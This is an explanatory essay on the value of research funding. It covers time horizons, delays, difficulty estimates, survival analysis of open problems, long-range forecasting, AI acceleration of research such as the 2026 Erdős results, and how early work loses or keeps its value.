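- *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, a pilot project for choosing cancer trials in the United States, assumed that each trial's results would matter for 10 years.
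- *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, on a way of repairing weakened arteries, also used 10 years, to allow for obsolescence and for new products from competitors.

Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, call the usual time horizons "seemingly arbitrary". They argue that analysts use the horizon as a stand-in for future changes in treatments, prices and evidence, and that modelling those changes directly would be better, though they warn that this is technically difficult. When they did so in a simplified example, the value of resolving all uncertainty about the decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of the facts that current research could establish tended to decline.

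The choice of horizon can greatly change an estimate. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, another trial could be worth at most £37 million to £170 million over 10 years, but only £8 million to £36 million over 2 years. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* considered a trial of alcohol treatment for people with HIV in East Africa. Perfect information was worth up to $14.8 million if the treatment programme ran for 20 years. If it ran for 10 years or 5, perfect information was worth nothing at the prices the analysts thought East African health services should pay for a year of healthy life, because no possible result would have changed the decision.

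Agricultural analysts count benefits over a longer period. The Australian grain research funder GRDC recommended a maximum of 40 years from the first year of the project, and Marshall and Brennan use the same limit in their example. Their project's value rises from $1,458,000 to $2,996,000 if its benefits stay at their peak until year 40 instead of ending when farmers stop using the innovation.

A trial usually has its answer within a few years, and these horizons cover the time in which doctors use it, so they aren't direct assumptions about when the discovery will arrive. But if the count begins when the research begins, the horizon also acts as a deadline. With a 10-year horizon, a trial that takes four years leaves six years of benefits and one that takes ten leaves none. Under GRDC's limit, an innovation that reached farmers in year 41 would be counted as worth nothing, even if it doubled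 every harvest from then on. The HIV vaccine study avoided this because its end date moved with the vaccine's arrival.

### What a delay does to the fusion estimate

In Cotton-Barratt's fusion estimate, the box model spreads the 50% chance of success evenly over about 156 years if budgets grow by 3% a year. Solutions in the first 23 of those years account for half of the estimated $22 per dollar, but only 15% of the probability of success.

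A dollar brings the solution forward by less time as the field's budget grows. It saves about 0.006 seconds if the solution comes this year, but only about 0.0003 seconds if it comes in a hundred years, when the budget would be about $96 billion.

Suppose that nobody can solve the problem for some number of years, whatever they spend. One way to model this is to move the whole 156-year window later and keep the 50% chance of success within it. Another is to keep the end of the window at 156 years from now and fit the same 50% chance into the years that remain. The table shows the value of an extra dollar today in both cases, and also when the budget never grows.

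| Years before a solution is possible | 3% growth, whole window moves later | 3% growth, end of window stays fixed | Budget stays at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22 | $22 | $100 |
| 20 | $12 | $14 | $100 |
| 50 | $5 | $7 | $100 |
| 100 | $1.1 | $2.5 | $100 |

With growing budgets, a 100-year delay removes about 90–95% of the value. Someone who was sure fusion was a century away but used the standard formula anyway would overstate the value of a dollar by a factor of roughly 9 to 20. A difference that large could easily change whether the research is worth funding.

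If nobody could have a working fusion plant for ten years, because of the time it takes to design and build one, moving the window ten years later would reduce the estimate from $22 to about $16. That change is within the factor of two or three by which Cotton-Barratt expected his assumptions to be off, but a 50-year delay would change the estimate by more than that.

The delay also implies a minimum difficulty. At 3% growth, the world's cumulative spending on fusion will be about 19 times its present level in a hundred years. If nobody can solve the problem before then, its difficulty must be at least 19 times what people have spent so far. The box model allows for difficulties that high, but it also gives a lot of weight to much lower ones, and most of the $22 comes from those.

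### When distance costs nothing

The last column of the table shows that distance alone doesn't cause the fall. Suppose the field spends $5 billion a year forever. It has spent about $167 billion so far, so reaching a hundred times that amount would take about 3,300 years. Under the box model, half of the probability of success lies more than 300 years in the future. An extra dollar brings the solution forward by the same six thousandths of a second, no matter when the solution comes. If an extra year of fusion power always has a present value of $1,000 billion, the dollar is worth 50% of $200, or $100. It is still worth $100 if a solution is impossible for the first thousand years.

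It is hard to believe that a dollar spent on a problem that people will probably not solve for 300 years does more good than a dollar spent on one they may solve in 20. That result depends on two assumptions that cause little error over short periods. One is that the benefit of having the solution grows at exactly the discount rate. The other is that a dollar of work today will still replace a full dollar of work in the distant future, even if scientists have changed their whole approach by then. If either assumption is wrong by 1% a year, the value of spending the dollar falls by about 10% over 10 years, 63% over 100 years and 95% over 300 years.

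An analyst who expects a solution in 10 years can therefore ignore a 1% error, but if the solution is 300 years away, the same error determines the answer. Similarly, whether a field's budget grows by 1% or 3% a year makes little difference to a dollar's value within a decade, but after a century a dollar is worth about seven times as much in the slower-growing field.

### A date is a guess about difficulty

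If an analyst knows how much a field will spend each year, each solution date implies one level of difficulty, measured in total spending. For example, if spending on fusion grows 3% a year, a solution in exactly 20 years implies a difficulty of about $300 billion, of which the world has already spent $167 billion. A stated date is therefore a point estimate of the difficulty. "Fusion by 2046" sounds like an ordinary forecast, but few people would claim to know the difficulty of fusion to the nearest $10 billion.

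Moorhouse's warning that a single best guess can overstate the value of extra work applies to some projects more than others. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, he compares giving cash to poor people, building a railway, and proving Fermat's last theorem, a seventeenth-century conjecture about whole numbers. Giving cash does about as much good per dollar at the end as at the start. A railway is useless until it is finished, but a point estimate is a reasonable shortcut because engineers know what it will cost to within a factor of two or three. The theorem was also worth little until someone proved it, but a point estimate would not have been reasonable because nobody could have said, when Fermat stated it, whether a proof would take six months or three centuries.

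Moorhouse criticizes a common argument for working on problems like the theorem. The argument starts with a problem that would be very valuable to solve in time. On the best guess of its difficulty, the world will fall just short and some extra work would be enough to solve it, so nearly all the value of the solution seems to depend on that work. Moorhouse says that arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can take this form. But if the difficulty could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, the extra work will probably make no difference, because the world will either succeed without it or fail despite it. He doesn't think people often make this mistake explicitly. He recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your work is unlikely to decide the outcome but still doing it if a small chance is enough to justify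 the effort.

Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a comment on Moorhouse's post that a point estimate can also make work look less valuable than it is. In the earlier example, the rest of the world will spend $100 billion before a deadline and you can add $10 billion. If your best guess of the difficulty is $1 trillion and you treat it as certain, you will conclude that your money can't help. Under the box model with a range from $10 billion to $100 trillion, the same money raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. If the problem is important enough, that could justify spending the whole $10 billion. Moorhouse agreed and said he should have mentioned this.

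Cotton-Barratt added that even for problems with a deadline, uncertainty about the deadline might make the value of time more gradual. Suppose a solution is worthless after some event that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Finishing after 19 years instead of 20 raises the chance of being in time from about 67% to 68%. Each year gained is then worth a little, much as it would be for a problem without a deadline.

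In the fusion example, which has no deadline, assuming a single solution date can make the estimated value of research too high or too low. If there is a 50% chance that the solution arrives in exactly 20 years, and otherwise it never arrives, an extra dollar is worth about $55. If the date is instead 78 years away, in the middle of the 156-year window, the dollar is worth $10. Spreading the same 50% over the whole window gives $22, so the optimistic date overstates the value by a factor of more than two, and the middle date understates it by about the same factor.

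Using the middle date underestimates the value because early solutions add more than late ones take away. If success were certain, a dollar would be worth $111 with a solution in year 20, $20 in year 78 and $3.60 in year 136. Years 20 and 136 are equally far from year 78, but the average of their values is $57, almost three times the value in year 78. When budgets grow, an analyst who can give only a range of dates should therefore calculate the value for each date and average those values, rather than average the dates.

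### When a short horizon is good enough

A stated date does little harm when people already know how to do the work. Cotton-Barratt uses the term "engineering problems" for work that consists of a known task repeated many times. In his example, proofreading, nobody knows exactly how long a page will take, but the time for a 100,000-word book is easier to predict because slow and quick pages balance out. Some research is similar, such as testing a long list of existing drugs against a disease when each test costs about the same. It may then be possible to estimate well when the tests will end, though perhaps not when they will find a drug that works. The HIV vaccine study based its dates on expert opinion and a known sequence of trials, yet the field is still far behind those dates.

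A cut-off on benefits is reasonable when the benefits fade for reasons the analyst can name. Marshall and Brennan describe a technology that lets farmers grow grain for $200 a tonne when the older method costs $300. It saves $100 a tonne until someone independently develops a method that costs $100. After that it saves nothing, because farmers would have switched to the cheapest method anyway. If the newest method had built on the earlier one, some of the benefit would continue. Marshall and Brennan think most farm innovations continue to provide some benefit in this way for some years, and they cite evidence that research affects output for at least 30 years. They therefore reject assuming either that benefits end as soon as farmers switch methods or that they stay at their peak until year 40.

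The benefits of research fade faster in some fields than in others. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* notes that new treatments appear less often for rare diseases than for cancer, so a rare-disease trial's result may stay useful for longer. It recommends testing how the estimate changes with the time horizon.

A high discount rate can also make a cut-off harmless. If a constant benefit starts today and never ends, the years after the fortieth account for only about 7% of its present value at a discount rate of 7% a year, but about 67% at 1%. At the lower rate, a 40-year cut-off would discard most of the research's value.

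A short time horizon leaves out little of the value when a field is growing fast and might succeed early. If the fusion budget grew by 10% a year and the other inputs to the formula stayed the same, about 86% of the value would come from solutions in the first 20 years, compared with 45% at 3% growth. But fast growth also makes the estimate more sensitive to whether early success is possible. If no solution could arrive for 50 years, the value of an extra dollar at 10% growth would fall from $22 to less than 20 cents.

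## How long do hard problems take, and can the date be forecast?

The value of work on fusion depended heavily on whether a solution was possible in the next few decades. An analyst can check that by looking at how long similar problems have taken or by asking experts for a date. But records of past research mostly cover problems that people solved, and hardly anyone has tested the accuracy of forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

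### Why solved problems give a misleading average

The average development time of all existing vaccines is too short an estimate for a new one, because it leaves out vaccines that have yet to be developed, such as one for HIV. The longer a problem takes to solve, the more likely it is to be missing from an average of this kind.

Cox and colleagues found that productivity gains from Australian farm research came at least ten years after the spending. A funder can use lags like this to estimate how long the benefits of successful research will take to arrive, but not how long it will take to make a discovery that nobody has made yet.

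Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that keep unsolved problems in the data. Medical statisticians use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they know each has lived at least until then. Similarly, a problem that has been open for 60 years takes at least 60 years to solve.

For example, suppose a field has six known problems. Three were solved after 5, 10 and 30 years, and the other three are still open after 20, 60 and 75 years. The solved problems took 15 years on average. But the six problems have been open for a combined 200 years, and three solutions in that time is a 1.5% chance per problem per year. At that rate, a new problem has an even chance of being solved within 46 years, and the average wait is about 67 years.

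This calculation assumes that the annual chance is the same for every problem in every year. Analysts can avoid that assumption with the Kaplan–Meier method, in which they go through the solutions in order and work out what fraction of the remaining problems stayed open each time:

- At year 5, five of the six problems stayed open.
- At year 10, four of the remaining five stayed open.
- At year 20, one unsolved problem leaves the count, because nobody knows yet what will happen to it later.
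- At year 30, two of the remaining three stayed open.

Multiplying 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 gives an estimate that 44% of problems are still open after 30 years. If each problem had a constant 1.5% chance of being solved each year, 64% would still be open. With only six problems, the difference may be random. It may also mean that the easier problems were solved first, in which case the annual chance for the remaining problems is below 1.5%.

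If nobody has ever solved a problem of a given kind, the data give only an upper limit on the annual chance of success. Suppose people have worked towards a goal for 100 years without success. If the annual chance were 3%, a failure that long would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. But it would happen 90% of the time if the annual chance were 0.1%, and 99.9% of the time if it were 0.001%. A century of failure therefore barely helps an analyst tell whether the average wait is 1,000 or 100,000 years.

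### How long famous conjectures stay open

Mathematics has unusually good records of when conjectures are posed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a survival analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In 2014, the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it updated the list with new solutions. Bergal doesn't state how many conjectures the list contains.

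The Kaplan–Meier curve closely matched a constant chance of solution of about 0.6% a year. This corresponds to a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after being posed. At that rate, the chance of a solution is about 6% in the first decade, 11% in the first two decades and 45% in the first century.

Given these numbers, the near-term solvability assumption would have been wrong about nine times in ten if it meant that a famous conjecture *will* be settled within 20 years, but right if it meant only that it *could* be, since a fair number were. The constant annual chance also agrees with Cotton-Barratt's box model for a steadily growing field.

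Bergal lists several possible biases. People may forget old conjectures that nobody settled, which would make the half-life look too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the half-life look too long for an ordinary problem. Few data points cover waits of several centuries, so the estimate is least reliable for the waits that matter most to a long-horizon goal.

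It is also unclear how far the half-life applies outside mathematics. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians can work on as soon as someone poses it, but a starship needs a series of inventions, and engineers may not be able to start on the later ones until the earlier ones are finished. In that case the annual chance of success is close to zero for a long time and rises later, so a constant rate would overstate the chance of early success.

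### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

If a funder can learn little from the records, it can ask experts. To find out how far Open Philanthropy should rely on forecasts of ten years or more, Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of past forecasts. He found it difficult to learn much from them (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

Many old forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. They could have meant a single universal vaccine or separate vaccines against several common diseases. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was precise enough to check, but it had no stated level of confidence. Without confidence levels, we can't tell whether a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated, having claimed 50% confidence,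 or overconfident, having claimed 90%.

Even precise forecasts are hard to judge without a simple method to compare them with, such as continuing the existing trend, because a forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only obvious things. Muehlhauser also found that most organisers had no plan to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. He commissioned another study of long-range forecasts from researchers whose earlier one had clear methods, but he found its results hard to learn from too. Long-range forecasting may still be possible, but a funder who trusts a forecast for 2060 can't point to a good record of similar forecasts.

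Better evidence came later, in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 to estimate the chance that various countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and test one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that countries' borders would change over the same periods. By 2022, the researchers could check all of these forecasts.

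They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also did better than a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. On both topics, accuracy fell as forecasts reached further into the future, but errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

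Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose easy questions in a calm period of history. They asked about slow-moving events, and the forecasters spent an average of about a minute on each country. The forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, so they had to round small risks up or down, and 65% of answers were zero. The study is still evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But specialists in nuclear weapons could see which countries already had weapons programmes, while a funder who asks when people will reach another star has no similar list of candidates.

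The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Years ahead | Specialists in nuclear weapons | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better on the two shorter periods. This doesn't help us choose between the 100-year forecasts, because the two groups gave almost the same answer. The 100-year question won't be resolved until 2097, unless someone uses a nuclear weapon before then.

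Forecasters also tend to underestimate how quickly small yearly chances add up. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance over 25 years and an 88% chance over a century. When the forecasters in Tetlock's study gave a five-year chance of 10% or more, most of their later figures were lower than a constant risk implies. An analyst who asks an expert for the chance of a solution in 10 years and in 100 years should therefore check whether both answers imply the same annual chance, or whether the expert has a reason to think it will change.

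### Why do so many predictions fall about twenty years ahead?

AI offers a larger set of predicted dates for a single research goal. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when AI would match human abilities. They reduced each prediction to a single year, usually the one its author gave or the middle of a range. For 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed had placed AI about as far ahead.

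Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, such as by a model or by intuition, and some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

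The predictions still clustered after Armstrong regrouped the data, with 36% falling 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% falling more than 75 years ahead. The share at 10 to 25 years was 54% among people working on general-purpose AI and 27% among other AI researchers, though these groups were small.

One common explanation is that predicting a solution in about twenty years makes a researcher's work seem relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The clustering also doesn't show that any particular date is wrong, and a prediction made in 2010 for the early 2030s could still come true. But funders have reason to be cautious when experts in any field predict a solution in twenty years, because people in AI made that prediction in many different decades.

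Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress through a lot of hard work, from insight, which depends on new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. For example, video games need creative work, but their release dates are usually not wildly wrong. Insight is much harder to predict. Testing a vaccine is mostly grind, and the scientists who forecast an HIV vaccine knew how long each stage would take. But they couldn't know how many candidates would fail before someone had the right idea.

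Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. They thought mathematicians rarely predicted when such a problem would be solved because mathematicians knew how hard that was. In 2012, they inferred from the hypothesis's age that a proof probably wasn't close.

### How much could AI speed up research?

All of these records come from a time when people did nearly all of the thinking in research. If AI systems take over much of that thinking, the annual chance of solving a problem could rise, and forecasts based on past data would then put solutions too far in the future.

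Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much faster research could go on a fixed budget. He is a different economist from the Charles Jones of the Jones law of motion. In his model, research consists of many tasks, such as reading earlier work, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. The effect of AI depends on three things:

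- the share of tasks that machines, including AI, can do
- how productive machines are at those tasks, compared with people and for the same money
- how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest, which Jones calls the strength of bottlenecks

Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a field, because doing more of the tasks AI does well can't fully replace the other tasks. A drug company that can design a million molecules in an afternoon still has to find out which are safe. Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a number called θ. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output of all the tasks, an average that low values dominate. If every task starts with an output of 1 and half of them become infinitely productive, the harmonic mean only rises from 1 to 2. The funder can do somewhat better by moving money from the fast tasks to the slow ones.

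Suppose that machines start with a third of research spending and people with two thirds. If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, all the money can go to people's tasks, and research goes 2.25 times as fast. If AI also takes over a quarter of people's tasks, the maximum is 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90% of them, the maximum is 225 times. With θ at −1, all three results follow from one rule:

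maximum speed of research = 1 / (share of today's spending on tasks that AI can't do)²

The large speedups require near-perfect machines. Suppose machines do half of all tasks at the start. If AI then takes over 90% of the rest, but machines become only ten times as productive, Jones's formula gives a speedup of about 14 times instead of 225. He also expects the long-run gain to be smaller than the initial one in fields where each advance makes the next one harder.

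In the box model's fusion example, the world needed about 156 years to reach a hundred times its past spending. If AI makes research four times as fast, each year's spending counts for four times as much, so the annual chance of solution rises at first from 0.32% to about 1.3%. But the total work done also grows faster, so the annual chance eventually falls back to about 0.32%.

The next table assumes that AI reaches the maximum speed immediately and stays there, while the fusion budget still grows by 3% a year.

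| Share of today's spending on tasks AI can't do | Maximum speed of research | Years to do a hundred times the past work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 156 |
| 67% | 2.25 | 129 |
| 50% | 4 | 110 |
| 30% | 11 | 78 |
| 10% | 100 | 23 |
| 7% | 225 | 12 |

If AI can do half of the work in a field, the end of this window is still a century away. At 90%, the whole window fits into roughly the period that the near-term solvability assumption covers. The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how good it is at a few of them, which is also Jones's main conclusion. His value for θ is less certain because it comes from an earlier study that compared teams of people rather than teams with different machines. That study covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1.

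### Open problems in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is one of the first fields where people can see the annual chance of solving a problem change. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says AI's greatest successes in the subject have come from problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), he left 1,179 conjectures, and AI tools had helped resolve around 100 of them by February. Much of the early help was finding existing solutions that people had overlooked, but in at least two cases the AI constructed an original proof.

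The mathematician Terence Tao confirmed the first of the largely autonomous proofs in January. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that another AI tool translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Tao warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones had never received serious attention. If nobody tried to solve a problem for 50 years, counting those years in a survival analysis would make the problem look harder than it is.

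He also pointed out that people announce successes but rarely report failures. That month, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of attempts in which one to two percent succeeded, mostly on easier problems. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test to deal with this and announced it on September 1 in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Every model tries every problem once, so failures count as well as successes. The model works without human help, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours of working time per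 problem. Because the problems were open when chosen, a model can't copy a complete solution from the literature (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Bloom had chosen the problems about three months earlier, so they had been open for a combined total of at most 17 problem-years since then. That is about one solution per problem per year, compared with 0.006 for the famous conjectures.

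The two groups of problems are different, so AI didn't necessarily cause all of this gap. Some of the 17 problems may have been solved without AI, and the test itself drew attention to them. The pace will probably slow as the easier problems run out. But at the old rate for famous conjectures, the expected number of solutions in those three months was about 0.1. 17 solutions are hard to explain without a large rise in the annual chance of a solution, at least for problems of this kind. An estimate that still used the 117-year half-life for such problems would be badly out of date.

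Company announcements are weaker evidence than Epoch AI's test. On August 1, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, had made ten further advances in mathematics, including solutions to three more Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine. Other mathematicians can check a published proof, but an announcement doesn't show how many problems the company tried, how much it spent or how much human help Astra had. A funder needs the success rate and the cost to estimate the annual chance of solving the next problem.

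On December 2, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Independent mathematicians need to check the proof carefully before anyone relies on it. If the proof is correct, it came 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala used the hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. Assuming the 117-year half-life, the chance of a proof in those 14 years was about 8%. One such event wouldn't show that the rate had changed, and the count of ordinary problems is better evidence.

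### Why experiments may hold other fields back

Jones contrasts pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, with drug development and particle physics, where much of it is experiment. In his model, very capable AI could speed up mathematics enormously and the other two only modestly. A computer can also check a formal proof using little compute, so an AI system can try thousands of arguments and discard the failures before a person reads anything. Nobody can check a thousand fusion plant designs that way unless a simulation is good enough to replace building them.

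Jones thinks history supports the idea of strong bottlenecks. He would need a lifetime to do by hand one step of a large statistical analysis that his computer does in a minute. Economists have had such computers for decades, but their understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one part of drug design vastly faster without greatly speeding up the whole process.

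However, computers and AlphaFold each took over only a few tasks. An AI system that could choose the experiments, operate the laboratory and interpret the results would take over many tasks at once. Jones's own model allows a very large speed-up in that case. AI could also reduce the number of experiments by ruling out poor candidates earlier. For an HIV vaccine, that would mean fewer failed trials, even if each trial took as long as before. The successes in mathematics don't show how large these effects will be, because mathematicians hardly need experiments.

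Progress in mathematics is also of limited use to a project like star travel if the main obstacles are energy, materials and the time needed to test equipment. Better mathematics might improve an engine's design, but it wouldn't show whether the engine still works after fifty years in space.

Jones's model also leaves out delays that more spending can't shorten. It measures progress for a given research budget, so slow tasks matter because they use up money. But some tasks take a fixed amount of time. In a vaccine trial, researchers have to wait until enough unvaccinated people catch the disease for a difference to show. Recruiting more people can shorten that wait, but finding out directly whether protection lasts thirty years takes thirty years.

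## Does work done today still count if the solution comes much later?

In the standard formula, a dollar spent on research today replaces a dollar of spending in the year of the solution, however distant that year is. In practice it could easily save less, because later scientists will have better tools or the field will have moved on to a different approach. It could also save more, for example if it trains people who then train others.

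### When waiting finishes the job sooner

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) asked when someone with a long calculation to run should buy a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and that the budget allows only one purchase. Someone who buys now is stuck with a slow machine until the job is done.

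Suppose the job would take N months on today's computer, and you wait s months before buying. Then:

total time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting one more month adds a month to the total, but it also cuts the running time by about 3.9% (ln 2 divided by 18). For a job of 100 months, that saves nearly four months, so waiting pays. For a job of 20 months it saves less than one, so you should start at once. The two effects balance when N is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. If the job is longer than that, you should wait until a new computer could finish it in 26 months:

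best wait in months = 26 × ln(N/26)

For example, a job that would take 41.2 months if started today is best started after a year. It then finishes 38 months from now, 3.25 months sooner than if it had started immediately. A ten-year job is best started after 40 months and takes five and a half years in total, including the wait.

Andrew Kennedy (2006) applied the same reasoning to star travel in *Interstellar Travel*. He described an "incentive trap", in which travellers keep putting off departure because they expect a faster ship to overtake them. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, starts with a ship that would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second. If achievable speed doubles every 100 years, a crew that leaves in 690 years would travel for only about 100 years and arrive 790 years from now.

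They could do slightly better by leaving earlier. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that the best time to leave is in about 635 years, with a journey of 145 years. That crew would arrive about 780 years from now, earlier than a crew that left at any other time. On the same assumptions, a crew that leaves in 400 years arrives 1,150 years from now, and one that leaves in 800 years arrives 847 years from now. The journey lasts about 145 years for the same reason that the best computation lasts 26 months, since 100/ln 2 is about 144. A starting speed ten times lower would add about 330 years to the wait but would not lengthen the journey.

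The best departure date depends heavily on how fast speeds grow. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that record speeds doubled every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, there is no point in waiting if today's ship could make the trip in under about 22 years. If speeds grew that quickly starting from the 12,000-year ship, the best departure would be about 137 years from now, five centuries sooner than Kennedy's date. Heller doesn't claim that the historical growth will continue.

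### Who pays for the better tools?

People who wait in these examples benefit from improvements that other people make. Astronomers with a long calculation, for example, don't have to design the next generation of chips. But a reader of Centauri Dreams objected that if everyone waited for next year's computers, nobody would buy this year's, and the industry would have no money to improve them. An engine for star travel may have no other buyers, in which case it won't get better while everyone waits.

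Kennedy replied that most readers had missed his point. He said that someone can calculate which departure will arrive first, given any kind of systematic growth. That is true for one crew in a growing civilisation, but it is less helpful to research funders because they often pay for the growth itself.

Research also differs from a voyage in that scientists can change their tools halfway through, so an early start needn't delay the result, though it may waste money. In 1982, the same reader ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine. Decades later, he could have run it in under two hours on a three-year-old home computer that cost $400, more than a million times as much computing per dollar. The money he spent on computer time in 1982 saved almost no money later, but he learned things by writing and testing the program that he would not have learned by waiting.

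An analyst can adjust the standard formula to account for better tools. If tools developed elsewhere make a dollar of research 2% more productive each year, a dollar spent today replaces about 67 cents of spending 20 years from now, but only 14 cents of spending a century from now. AI could make productivity rise much faster in fields where it can do most of the tasks. This is a reason to postpone work such as routine data analysis, but not work that the future tools depend on.

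### Work that stops being useful

Even excellent work can turn out to be irrelevant. A detailed study of one type of fusion reactor may be of little use if engineers eventually build another type. Relevance loss is the yearly chance that a piece of work stops being useful to the eventual solution. If it is 2%, the chance that work done today is still useful after n years is 0.98ⁿ. The table compares this rate with a lower and a higher one.

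| Relevance loss per year | Still useful after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

A loss of 2% a year reduces the fusion estimate from $22 per dollar to about $13, if a solution is possible from the first year. That change is within the two- or threefold error that Cotton-Barratt expected from his assumptions. If nobody could solve the problem for 50 years, the same loss would reduce the estimate from about $5 to $1.10. With a delay of 100 years, it would fall from $1.10 to 9 cents, so the research would cost more than it was worth.

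Relevance loss also removes the odd result that, when the field's budget never grows, the estimate doesn't depend on how far away a solution is. Without relevance loss, the estimate was $100 per dollar even if a solution was impossible for a thousand years. With a loss of 2% a year, it falls to about $17 if there is no delay, and to at most $13 if a solution is impossible for the first century.

The 2% is only an illustration, and there is little evidence for any particular rate. Ord discussed this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He compared people to someone nearsighted, who can't make out the shape of distant things. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more important, that a different part of the problem mattered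 more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had "less than a tenth" of the expected value of the same research done later. He expected most of the risk from AI to come in 25 to 35 years. Losing nine tenths of the value over that time equals a loss of 6% to 9% a year. But besides relevance loss, his figure includes better tools and work that others would have done anyway. An analyst who treats it all as relevance loss and then subtracts for the other two would count them twice.

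A single rate can also mislead because some results stay useful much longer than others. A mathematical proof stays true, while a control program for one machine may be useless once the machine is retired. If half of a project's results never lose their relevance and the other half lose it at 5% a year, about 50% of the results are still useful after a century. Applying the average rate of 2.5% to everything would give 8%. For distant goals, asking which results could still matter in a hundred years is therefore better than guessing one rate for the whole project.

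### What is better done early

Ord describes three kinds of work that gain from an early start:

- Course-setting is finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, each year of delay wastes another year of everyone's effort.
- Self-improvement is anything that makes people or organisations permanently better at the work, such as education. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because there are more years in which to use it.
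- Growth is using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting people who then recruit others. Ord thinks an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred extra hours of work.

Money, skills and political influence lose less value to nearsightedness than specific research does, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Ord therefore recommended more course-setting, self-improvement and growth in the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. He thought early work of this kind could be ten times as valuable as the same work done later. Specific research might lose nine tenths of its value by being done early, so the two effects differ by a factor of a hundred, though both figures are rough judgments.

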